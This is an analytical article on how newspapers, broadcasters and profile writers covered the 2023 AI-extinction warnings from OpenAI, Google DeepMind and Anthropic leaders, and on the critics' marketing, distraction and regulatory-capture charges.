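# How the press received AI chief executives' extinction warnings in 2023

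## What did the AI chief executives say in 2023?

In the spring of 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, publicly warned that advanced AI might cause human extinction. Press coverage was heavy and divided. Some outlets reported the warnings as straight news, some profiled the executives, and others published pieces arguing that the warnings were advertising or that they drew attention away from damage AI was already doing. By October two well-known AI researchers, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, were accusing lab leaders of exaggerating the danger to win rules that would favour their own companies.

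Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. "Existential risk" also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control, even if people survive. Critics of the warnings usually contrast both with present harms, meaning damage that AI already does or is about to do, such as biased decisions, false information, surveillance and lost jobs.

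Sam Altman ran OpenAI, a San Francisco company founded in 2015 that makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E. In March 2023 it released GPT-4, then its most advanced large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and can therefore hold a conversation). Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, described OpenAI's unusual structure, with a nonprofit in charge, a cap on investors' profits and a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft. Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind, which was building Google's next big model, Gemini, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). Dario Amodei ran Anthropic, which was obscure enough that Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*, explained to Fortune's readers that it was a startup of researchers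 who had broken away from OpenAI. Anthropic was also building large language models, so the three men were direct competitors.

### The March letter

Altman had already said at a venture capital event early in 2023 that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us", a line that Fortune (2023) was calling infamous by the end of March. But the year's argument started with an open letter from outside the companies, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The March letter called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

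The letter's reasons included propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important for the leading labs to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models, and said that point had come.

More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, Kahn reported, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. The count has since reached 31,810. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, been its largest initial donor, left its board in 2018 and criticised its turn towards profit. He was also an external adviser to the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the letter, according to BBC News' *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training*. In its *FAQs about FLI's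 Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute admitted that someone had maliciously added false names to the list before it was ready to publish.

None of the three chief executives signed the letter calling for a pause. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, later counted Altman and Hassabis among the leading players who "sat out" the letter. Fortune found no signature from anyone at OpenAI as of 30 March, though some DeepMind researchers did sign. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune's Kahn that debating different approaches to safety was helpful, and pointed to an old blog post. Altman did not comment until mid-April, when he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He added that OpenAI was not training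 a successor to GPT-4.

The organisers guessed that the labs would have liked a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going. That guess looks more plausible now than it did then. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. But they did not ask any company to slow down yet, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

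### May 2023

Geoffrey Hinton said on 1 May that he had left Google. He was 75, had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, and had done much of the neural network research behind chatbots. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had "acted very responsibly". He had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. Because he had just given up his job at one of the companies, his case was hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings were salesmanship.

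Three days later, Altman and Amodei went to the White House to discuss AI's risks with Vice President Kamala Harris, and President Biden dropped in. At the end of the month, Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that Hassabis had met them too. But the White House (2023) list of attendees included Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and not Hassabis.

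On 16 May Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur known for doubting the current technology. Altman's best-known line came from an exchange that the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), gives in full. Senator Richard Blumenthal, in the chair, read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

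Altman's answer was vaguer than its reputation suggests. He did not mention extinction, even though Blumenthal had just read Altman's own words on the subject back to him.

Altman was more definite about rules. In his opening statement he suggested that the government consider "licensing and testing requirements" for models "above a threshold of capabilities". Under licensing, a company would need government permission to build or release the most capable models, roughly as a drug maker needs approval to sell a medicine. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Marcus, a critic of the companies, wanted to go further by setting up a Cabinet-level organisation for AI. Much of the questioning was about more immediate concerns. Senator Josh Hawley asked about the manipulation of voters, and Senator Marsha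 Blackburn asked about songwriters whose work might have been used in training.

Six days after the hearing, Altman described in writing the danger he had left out of that answer. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, gave "the possibility of existential risk" as a reason for acting early. The three thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict their use.

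Altman and his colleagues also wrote that companies and open-source projects working below a "significant capability threshold" should not have to deal with licences or audits. Anyone may download, run and modify an open-source model. If the developer releases only the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, people often call the model open-weight. OpenAI kept its own best models closed, and Altman told the Senate that the company shared their weights with nobody except Microsoft.

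All three chief executives met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on 24 May. Their joint statement with him, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), describes a discussion of risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The meeting took place almost a week before the release of the extinction warning that made the headlines.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published its *Statement on AI Risk* (the May statement) on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority for the whole world, alongside such dangers as pandemics and nuclear war.

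More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, by Roose's count. They included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Sutskever and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. People from well outside the industry signed too, such as the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organisers confirmed each signature by email or in person, and points out that Meta's leaders had not signed. Neither LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, nor Musk signed.

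The sentence does not propose a pause, licensing or any other policy. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that this was deliberate, because a long list of policies would have diluted the message and the aim was to unite people who disagreed about remedies. It also meant that the statement committed its signatories to little. Meyer observed that Altman had criticised the March letter for lacking nuance and had now signed a 22-word statement with hardly more, although it left out the contentious pause.

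### The three charges

The chief executives had said that the product they were racing one another to build might kill everyone. Roose called this an "unusual position". Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked why anyone would release and keep improving a technology they feared so much. She pointed out that AI's makers could slow it down, unlike a tsunami.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had offered an answer in their post the week before. They expected the technology to lead to a much better world, and they thought trying to stop it would be risky and probably futile, because costs were falling and more developers were building it. They wrote that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. Their reasoning is coherent, but it is also what one would expect from a company that intends to keep building the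 technology, and some journalists and researchers looked for a less flattering explanation.

Critics made three charges, which are easy to confuse. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made all three in two sentences on Twitter in March, which Kahn quoted. He wrote that the March letter "further fuels A.I. hype", makes present harms harder to tackle, and would probably benefit the companies it was meant to regulate. None of the three chief executives had signed that letter, so the charges are older than the May statement and did not at first depend on anyone's motives.

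None of these charges is directly about whether AI could cause extinction, since an executive can profit from a warning or sincerely believe it whether or not it is correct. Each charge also concerns something different, so one can be true while another is false.

The marketing argument is the claim that warnings of extinction advertise the power of the product. Meyer made a version of it on the day the May statement appeared, writing that the text "bigs up the perceived power of the technology" while committing the signatories to nothing. The useful evidence about the executives' motives is what they said in private and before they had anything to sell. Hendrycks, who organised the statement and so was not a neutral witness, described it as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then voiced their worries only privately, which would count against a marketing motive. Even sincere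 warnings could have worked as marketing, depending on whether the talk of danger in fact attracted customers and investors.

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction takes attention or resources away from present harms. In a post that Goudarzi quoted, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, compared the signatories to villains from the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, shouting about a monster "to distract everyone from their practices". Bender was alleging intent, but honest warnings could also have this effect, so good intentions do not refute the argument. The Center for AI Safety said in its press release that it was crucial to address the harms people were already suffering, and the organisers of the March letter said much the same. Testing the argument requires measuring how much coverage, money and legislative time present harms received before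 and after the warnings.

The capture argument is the claim that executives stressed extinction risk to obtain rules that would burden their competitors. It is named after regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests instead of the public's. The suspected beneficiaries are the companies already leading the market, which can afford lawyers and safety tests that a small firm or a volunteer open-source project cannot. Ng was close to this position as early as March, when he called the idea of governments pausing technologies they did not understand "anti-competitive". The evidence that would settle the question is mostly outside journalism, in the wording of the proposals, the costs they would have imposed on each kind of developer, and what the companies' lobbyists asked for once legislators were considering actual bills. The exemption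 for smaller developers in OpenAI's blog post is some evidence against the claim, but weaker evidence than a lobbying record would be.

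## How did newsrooms report the extinction warnings?

The New York Times had the May statement before the Center for AI Safety released it. A post on the technology discussion site Slashdot, *AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, preserves an early version of the Times story, in which the industry leaders are still "planning to warn" the public. The reporter, Kevin Roose, therefore had a head start on most of his competitors. His finished report of 30 May 2023 is careful, and it is a good example of how reporters covered the warning as straight news and what they tended to leave out.

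### The New York Times report

The New York Times ran the headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". As is usual in straight news, the headline attributes the claim to the people who made it and takes no position on whether they were right.

Roose opened with the warning, quoted the statement in full and then listed the people behind it. He named the three chief executives first, then Hinton and Bengio, and noted that LeCun had not signed. By this point readers knew what the claim was, but their only reason to believe it was the eminence of its supporters.

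Later in his report, Roose turned to nearer worries, such as propaganda and the loss of white-collar jobs, and then wrote that some people expected "societal-scale disruptions" within a few years. He candidly added that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen", and the report comes no closer than this to describing how AI might kill anyone.

Hendrycks is the first person quoted in Roose's report, and the only one quoted from an interview. He told Roose that people were wrong to think there were only "a handful of doomers". Roose offered no second source for this, although Hendrycks had organised the statement.

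Roose gave the sceptics one two-sentence paragraph and did not name or quote any of them. He wrote that they thought the technology too immature to threaten humanity and worried more about biased and incorrect answers. In the next paragraph, he answered them with the view of unnamed "others" that AI was improving very fast. He did not mention the suspicion that the warning was good for business, although he noted that many signatories were racing their competitors to build the technology.

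Altman's support for licensing comes later still, in a single sentence after the proposal for an international agency. Roose does not ask who would gain from licences. The report mentions both the rivalry and the licences, so a reader inclined to the capture argument could have pieced it together, but the two are several paragraphs apart and Roose does not connect them. The report ends with Altman telling the Senate that he wanted to work with the government to stop the technology going wrong.

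The organisers showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, before it reached the big AI labs. In CNN's report, *AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of ‘extinction’ risk*, Fung (2023) traced the idea to David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge. The chief executives therefore joined a campaign that other people had started. They could still have signed for selfish reasons, but it is hard to describe the statement as something the companies invented to sell their products.

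### The Los Angeles Times and its headline

The Los Angeles Times' headline, *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), is as neutral as the New York Times's, but the article's web address still contains the question "is it a marketing ploy".

Publishing software commonly builds a web address from an early headline and keeps it when editors change the wording. So somebody at the paper probably wrote a more suspicious headline and somebody else replaced it. The page has no editor's note, and the change could have come before publication, so it is unclear when the headline changed or whether readers ever saw the original. Government Technology's *Risk of Extinction from AI?*, a syndicated copy, appears to use a slightly earlier edit of the text, but the trade magazine gave it a new headline, which called the warning "vague", so it does not settle the question.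 Without a dated copy of the original page, there is no basis for saying that the editors replaced the first headline because they were afraid to run it.

After a neutral account of the statement, the Los Angeles Times reported suspicion about the motives behind it. It cited a tweet by the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque and speculated that the campaign might be connected with executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper compared this with Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then got "a seat at the table". It also cited its columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that doomsaying suited Altman's marketing.

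This is more than the New York Times offered on motive, but the reporting is thin. Nobody quoted in the report had spoken to the paper, and the quotations came from Twitter, the Center's website, the New York Times and Merchant's column. The Center did not immediately answer a question about its donors. It is fair to ask about opaque funding, but the funding would support the capture argument only if it came from the AI companies, and the paper had no evidence that it did.

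### Agencies and broadcasters

The Associated Press supplies stories to other outlets, so its report appeared in many places, including the website of the American public broadcaster PBS. O'Brien, who wrote it, quoted three supporters of the statement: Hendrycks, Krueger and Bill McKibben. He gave the opposition one sentence, in which "some critics" complained that such warnings hyped the makers' products and distracted from regulation of real-world problems. He summarized the marketing and distraction arguments fairly but did not name the critics.

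The supporters' quotations in O'Brien's report are more useful than most. Hendrycks said that nobody was claiming that GPT-4 or ChatGPT posed this danger in their present form, a point many other reports did not state. Krueger explained that a system would not need to be conscious, or to set its own goals, to threaten humanity. McKibben, whose subject is climate change and who could not easily be accused of promoting a chatbot, thought it would be "smart to actually think this one through".

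Reuters' *AI threat on par with ‘pandemics and nuclear war’, industry executives warn* (2023) also reported that Altman had complained the week before that the European Union's planned AI law was overregulation. He had threatened to leave Europe, then changed his mind within days when politicians objected. Reuters drew no conclusion from this, but it was the most relevant detail in any of the agency stories to the question of how much regulation Altman really wanted.

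CNN and ABC News gave the doubters less room. Fung wrote that current chatbots mostly reproduce patterns from their training data and "do not think for themselves", and that human-like AI was still far off. But he named no critics, although they had been objecting on Twitter for most of the day by the time CNN last updated the article, more than eight hours after publishing it. At ABC, Zahn (2023) mentioned in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* that the musician Grimes had signed the warning. Zahn also explained that ChatGPT can write an essay on Shakespeare or a list of travel tips, but did not say how such technology could lead to human extinction.

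BBC News' *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* did better, following the statement directly with "But others say the fears are overblown" and then naming three critics. LeCun had tweeted that AI researchers mostly reacted to prophecies of doom by "face palming". Narayanan had earlier told the BBC that current AI was nowhere near capable enough for such disasters. Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI was more worried about biased automated decisions and misinformation. The report also included replies from Hendrycks and the prime minister, who wanted the public to "be reassured".

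The BBC also listed four disaster scenarios from the Center's website:

- People could turn AI tools for discovering drugs to making chemical weapons.
- AI-generated misinformation could destabilise society.
- A few regimes could use AI for surveillance and censorship.
- Humans could become dependent on machines, as in the film *Wall-E*.

None of these scenarios, as the BBC described them, ends with everyone dead. In *Wall-E* the humans are idle and overweight, but they survive. Surveillance and dependence fit the wider idea of existential risk better than they fit "extinction", the word in the headline. One CBS News report, from a local station, came closer to describing extinction with the suggestion that malicious people might deliberately release an AI that tried to harm humanity.

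Television reports had even less time for explanation. ABC News' *AI experts warn of human extinction* (2023), one of ABC's items on 31 May, lasted 52 seconds. Its caption says that AI could wipe out humanity "if it gets into the wrong hands". The statement has no such condition, and its best-known signatories were also worried about AI that escapes the control of well-meaning people. Channel 4 News introduced *Artificial intelligence could cause ‘human extinction’, AI leaders warn* (2023) by calling the signatories "tech geniuses and entrepreneurs" and asking whether world leaders would have any idea what to do, but did not ask whether the signatories were right.

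### "Experts" or "executives"?

News outlets used different labels in their headlines for the people who signed the warning. The BBC called them "experts", as did Fox News in *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'* (Cohen, 2023). CNN used the same word the next day in *Experts are warning AI could lead to human extinction* (Darcy, 2023), a headline that also asked whether "we" were taking the warning seriously enough. The New York Times called them "industry leaders", and the Financial Times called them "AI executives". The Center for AI Safety called them "Top AI Scientists" in its own press release.

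Each of these descriptions was accurate for some of the 350 or more signatories. But "experts" suggests disinterested knowledge and "executives" suggests a financial stake, so the choice of word affected how much a reader would trust the warning before reading it.

Reporters also tended to make the statement stronger than it was. It calls for the risk of extinction to be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, which does not mean that the dangers are equally large or likely. In the Financial Times, *AI executives warn its threat to humanity rivals ‘pandemics and nuclear war’* (Criddle, 2023) presented them as comparable. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) began with a warning that AI could soon be smarter than people and that it was time to impose limits, neither of which is in the statement. Newsrooms were not solely to blame, because the headline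 on the Center's press release put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

### The British front pages

On 31 May, three of the twelve British titles in the Press Association's round-up, Guernsey Press' *What the papers say* (2023), led with AI. BBC News' *'Covid cover-up' and 'AI extinction fears'* gives their headlines as "AI pioneers fear extinction" in the Times, "AI creators fear the extinction of humanity" in the i, and "A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'" in the Daily Mail. The words the Mail put in quotation marks do not appear in the statement. In *A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'*, the Mail's science editor, Allen, attributed the claim to industry leaders and named their three companies in her third sentence.

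The Times shows why coverage should not be judged by headlines. Its lead story included the distraction argument, along with an accusation about motive. It quoted Carissa Véliz, also of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, who said that AI could do enormous damage without threatening humanity's existence, and that talk of extinction distracted from problems that some chief executives "do not want to face".

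Four of the other papers led with the row over Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages. The Financial Times led with Turkey and NATO, and the Daily Star led with a story about a beluga whale it suspected of spying.

### Reports led by doubt

Some outlets started from the objections. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quoted Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which campaigns on AI's present harms, calling the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it "a form of bluffing". The magazine also quoted Hendrycks, who thought it reckless to attend only to present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. In his last quote, Rushkoff was gentler than the headline, saying of the signatories, "They mean well. Most of them." The magazine also misreported the warning by putting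 the phrase "extinction crisis" in quotation marks and attributing it to the group behind the warning.

Vice was blunter. The headline of its *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'* went on to describe the same executives as "Trying to Find the Guy Who Did This", an internet joke from a comedy sketch in which a man dressed as a hot dog helps to look for whoever crashed a hot-dog-shaped car into a shop. Emily Bender told Vice that the statement looked like a "media stunt" which made the technology seem "way more powerful and effective than it is". Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, thought companies such as OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from data consent and false information. Vice did not mention that Hugging Face is also an AI company, whose business is distributing open-source models, so a critic could have a commercial interest too.

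Vice wrote in its own voice that the statement came from "the exact same people" who were profiting from AI. That was true of Altman but not of McKibben or the many academics who signed, and Hinton had just left his job at Google. Vice did not quote any interviews with supporters of the statement.

Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted critics from Twitter and other publications, including Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist who called the extinction claim "BS", and Émile Torres, a historian of ideas about human extinction, who said the signatories would never sign a similar document about harms their companies were already causing. Salon suggested that frightening language might help OpenAI win corporate and perhaps government contracts, though it admitted that it was too early to speculate about government contracts. It gave no example of a customer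 who had bought anything out of fear.

The left-leaning site Common Dreams suspected insiders "with billions of dollars at stake" of trying to persuade officials that the industry could regulate itself. Kantrowitz had suspected nearly the opposite, that executives wanted regulation and a hand in writing it. Both could be partly right about different people. But the disagreement suggests that these writers started from a financial interest and inferred a motive from it, which is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis but does little to confirm it.

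This kind of coverage has continued. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took his estimate for a blunder or for fear marketing ahead of the company's share sale.

Scepticism was unexpected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which former members of the Manhattan Project had founded to warn the world about the atomic bomb they had helped build. Goudarzi asked why AI's makers did not stop, and whether the loudest voices were the clearest about what the technology could currently do. The following week the Columbia Journalism Review asked the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, whether the people she criticised were so different from the magazine's founders. Mecklin answered that she had only noted differing views, and that he saw no inconsistency.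 Her piece went further than that, suggesting that it might be time "to put the brakes on". Mecklin thought the warnings would be useful if they made governments take AI's dangers seriously.

### Ten reports compared

The table covers ten of the May reports, hand-picked as prominent and contrasting pieces, so its counts cannot show how common each kind of report was. Measuring that would take large-sample studies.

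| Report | Named critics | How extinction could happen | Signatories' commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roose, New York Times | None | No account | Rivalry only |
| Los Angeles Times | Kantrowitz, Merchant | List of dangers | Yes |
| O'Brien, Associated Press | None | Loss of control, in general terms | One sentence, from unnamed critics |
| Fung, CNN | None | No account | No |
| Zahn, ABC News | None | No account | No |
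| BBC News | LeCun, Narayanan, Renieris | Four scenarios, none ending in extinction | Wealth of AI firms, with no link to the warning |
| Popular Science | Baker, Rushkoff | No account | Yes |
| Vice | Luccioni, Bender, Raji | No account | Yes |
| Salon | Rofer, Torres and others | No account | Yes |
| Goudarzi, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Bender | No account | Implied |

Six of the ten reports named a critic, and five said the signatories might gain from the warning. None explained, step by step, how an AI system might cause human extinction. The omission is most damaging in the sceptical reports, because Vice, Salon and Popular Science dismissed a claim whose reasoning their readers never saw. But readers of the neutral reports had to take the same claim on trust. The statement itself contained no argument, and few reporters looked for one on the day it was released.

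### A dispute by July

Newsrooms soon ran stories about critics of the warnings too. On 4 June the news agency AFP published *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023), an interview with Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in May. Marcus said he was not very worried about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were "not that concrete".

By 21 July ABC News was reporting the subject as a disagreement, a large change from its report of 30 May. It described the dispute as looming over "surging industry" in its headline, which survives in AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). ABC quoted LeCun, who had called fears of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", and Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, who said much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis".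 Isabelle Jones of the campaign Stop Killer Robots argued that looking only at the future meant neglecting existing harms.

Supporters of the warnings eventually had to explain their reasoning too. Hendrycks told ABC that someone might ask a future AI for instructions on making a biological weapon, or that competition might push businesses to adopt AI so widely that the world economy came to depend on it. He thought extinction was more likely than not without international coordination. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued more generally that systems more intelligent than humans would have more power over the world than humans do, just as humans have more power than other species. Asked why the May statement lacked detail, Russell said that specifics lead to arguments about which scenario is most plausible. That reasonably explains why a coalition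 would avoid specifics, but it does not help readers judge whether the scenarios are plausible.

ABC's report was much more informative than its predecessor, though ABC did not discuss what Altman or Hassabis might gain from the warnings or assess which side had the better case. OpenAI and Google did not immediately respond to ABC's questions. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a Yale management professor who brings chief executives together for meetings, told ABC that people were looking to the experts and "experts are split on this".

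Both believers and sceptics told ABC that they wanted the government to regulate AI. Russell called it "poisonous" to suggest that policymakers could not deal with present and future dangers at the same time. Myers West expected the two sides to disagree again once they discussed the details of regulation.

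## How did profiles and broadcast interviews portray the executives?

Reporters covering the 22-word statement had only a few hours, so they could find out little about whether the signatories meant it. Profile writers had weeks or months, and many had long conversations with the people concerned, so their work is a better source of evidence about motive. Of seven prominent profiles that American publications ran between March and December 2023, five were about Altman, one was about his company, and one, by Kevin Roose of the New York Times, was about Anthropic. Hassabis appeared mainly in a television report about Google.

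In January, *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) introduced Altman to Fortune's readers as a successful businessman, the founder who had built "the world's hottest technology with billions from Microsoft". By the spring, journalists were describing a man who was harder to categorize because he both sold a product and warned people about it.

### Altman on ABC News

ABC's Rebecca Jarvis interviewed Altman on 15 March, as OpenAI was launching GPT-4. The written version, Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), quotes him as saying people should be happy "that we are a little bit scared of this".

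The fears Sam Altman described to ABC's Rebecca Jarvis were fairly modest. He worried about large-scale disinformation, cyberattacks and how quickly jobs might disappear. He did not share what ABC called a "common sci-fi fear", that AI might make its own decisions and plot to take over the world. He said the model "waits for someone to give it an input" and was "very much in human control".

Altman signed the May statement less than eleven weeks after playing down the risk of an AI apocalypse in a March interview with ABC. The two positions are compatible if he was talking about GPT-4 in March and about future systems in May. But ABC presented his answer as a verdict on the whole idea, and did not compare it with his "lights-out for all of us" remark from earlier in the year. The interview also does not fit well with the view that Altman used the apocalypse as an advertisement, because he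 played it down to a national television audience in the week of his biggest launch.

Altman was much keener to talk about other developers, who he said would not "put some of the safety limits that we put on". Two days after ABC published the interview, Fortune put the same warning in a headline, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers* (Mollman, 2023). The worry is reasonable, but it also casts OpenAI as the careful company, and ABC quoted no competitor or independent expert who might have disagreed. The only other person ABC interviewed for the article was Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Jarvis usefully got Altman to admit that the model confidently makes things up, but the article's figure for GPT-4's improvement in accuracy also came from OpenAI.

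Other interviewers gave Altman an even more comfortable role. At The Free Press, the interviewer described the forecast of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone, and asked whether AI was the end of the world or the dawn of a new one. The interviewer continued, "To answer that question, I reached out to Sam Altman." Altman could say what he believed, but he was a poor choice to settle the matter because his company's future depended on the answer.

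Kara Swisher, a veteran technology journalist known for tough interviews, had a more ambiguous exchange with Sam Altman in New York magazine's *On With Kara Swisher Sam Altman* (2023). When Altman asked how she thought OpenAI was doing, she replied, "I think you're saying the right things." She may have meant this as praise, or as a reminder that she had only heard him talk.

### Two profiles in one weekend

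The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal both profiled Altman over the same weekend at the end of March. The Profile, a newsletter that normally recommends articles about two different people, featured the same person twice for the first time in its history in *The King of ChatGPT & the AI Crusader*.

Cade Metz's profile of Sam Altman in the Times was headlined "The ChatGPT King Isn't Worried, but He Knows You Might Be". Berber Jin and Keach Hagey called theirs "The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader". Both headlines qualify their admiration. Metz's presents Altman as calm about something that frightens other people, and Jin and Hagey's expresses doubt about him with the word "contradictions".

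Journalists also repeat anecdotes from Altman's childhood. According to The Common Reader's *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World*, they note "with shorthand milestones" that he fixed the family's video recorder at three and learned to code at eight. Such details make a profile readable, but they suggest that he is exceptional before the writer has examined anything he has done, and they don't show whether his forecasts at 37 are right.

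### Google on 60 Minutes

For a 60 Minutes episode that CBS broadcast on 16 April, Scott Pelley visited Google's Californian campus and DeepMind's London laboratory, and tried Google's new chatbot, Bard, with Google executives beside him. The transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, is full of awe. Pelley compared the moment to the arrival of fire, agriculture and electricity, and said "I am rarely speechless" when Bard completed a six-word story about unworn baby shoes.

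Pelley also did some checking. Bard had recommended five books on inflation, and CBS found days later that none of them existed. In the sharpest question of either broadcast, Pelley challenged Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, by saying that the company did not fully understand the technology and had still "turned it loose on society". Pichai answered that he did not think people fully understood the human mind either. Pelley then returned to Bard's short story. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) reported a post in which Emily Bender, the linguist who later criticised the May statement, called Pichai's answer a "rhetorical sleight of hand". She argued that companies do not turn human beings loose on society, so our ignorance about minds is no excuse for releasing software.

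The weakest part of the broadcast was about Bengali. Pelley told viewers that some AI systems were teaching themselves unexpected skills, and that one Google program had adapted to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, said that with very little prompting it could now translate "all of Bengali". Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's Ethical AI team before the company fired her, replied that Google had most likely trained the model on Bengali. Bender asked how anyone could test a claim about all of a language.

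The error about languages mattered because it supported a step in the argument for extinction risk, that if a machine acquires abilities its makers did not give it, they may be unable to predict or control it. By accepting Google's anecdote without consulting Mitchell before the broadcast, Pelley made the product look both more impressive and more dangerous.

Pelley introduced Hassabis as a former child chess champion and a pioneer whom investors had once ignored. Hassabis could also describe a scientific achievement, DeepMind's program for working out the shapes of proteins, which few others in the year's coverage of chatbots could do. Asked whether change would come too fast for people to adapt, Hassabis said, "I don't think so," and compared AI to smartphones. The interview came six weeks before Hassabis signed the May statement, and Pelley did not ask him about extinction.

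Critics get one sentence in the transcript, and none are named. Pelley covered Google's commercial position better, telling viewers that Microsoft had attacked its dominance of search and that the company was now in a race. But he did not ask whether the race had anything to do with Google's decision to give the program access. Two days later, Fordyce and Murray (2023) made that connection in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws*, writing that a "press-shy" and "very worried" company had gone on a PR offensive, and that Pichai was trying to "travel the high road" by being open about the technology's problems. Admitting to flaws can be good public relations even when the flaws are real, as with the five books Bard made up.

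### Kevin Roose inside Anthropic

In July Roose published "Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism", which depended on Anthropic letting him talk to its staff. In it he mentioned the suspicion that extinction warnings were good for business, which he had not mentioned in his New York Times report on the May statement six weeks earlier.

Roose's main evidence was the mood in the office. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison, 2023), Roose wrote that "dread was a dominant theme". He felt like a food writer sent to a fashionable new restaurant whose kitchen staff wanted to talk about "nothing but food poisoning". He raised the possibility that the fear was marketing, and answered it with what he had seen in the office, where people kept returning to disaster when he had come to write about a chatbot.

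Roose's reporting is better evidence about whether the fear was real than anything a reporter could have got from the statement. A chief executive can rehearse a line about extinction, but it would be hard to get a whole office to fake anxiety for a visitor, and Roose spoke to employees much more junior than those who deal with the press. However, everyone knew he was a journalist, Anthropic had chosen to let him in, and the company attracted people who were already worried about AI. His reporting counts against the idea that the fear was fake, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the fear was useful.

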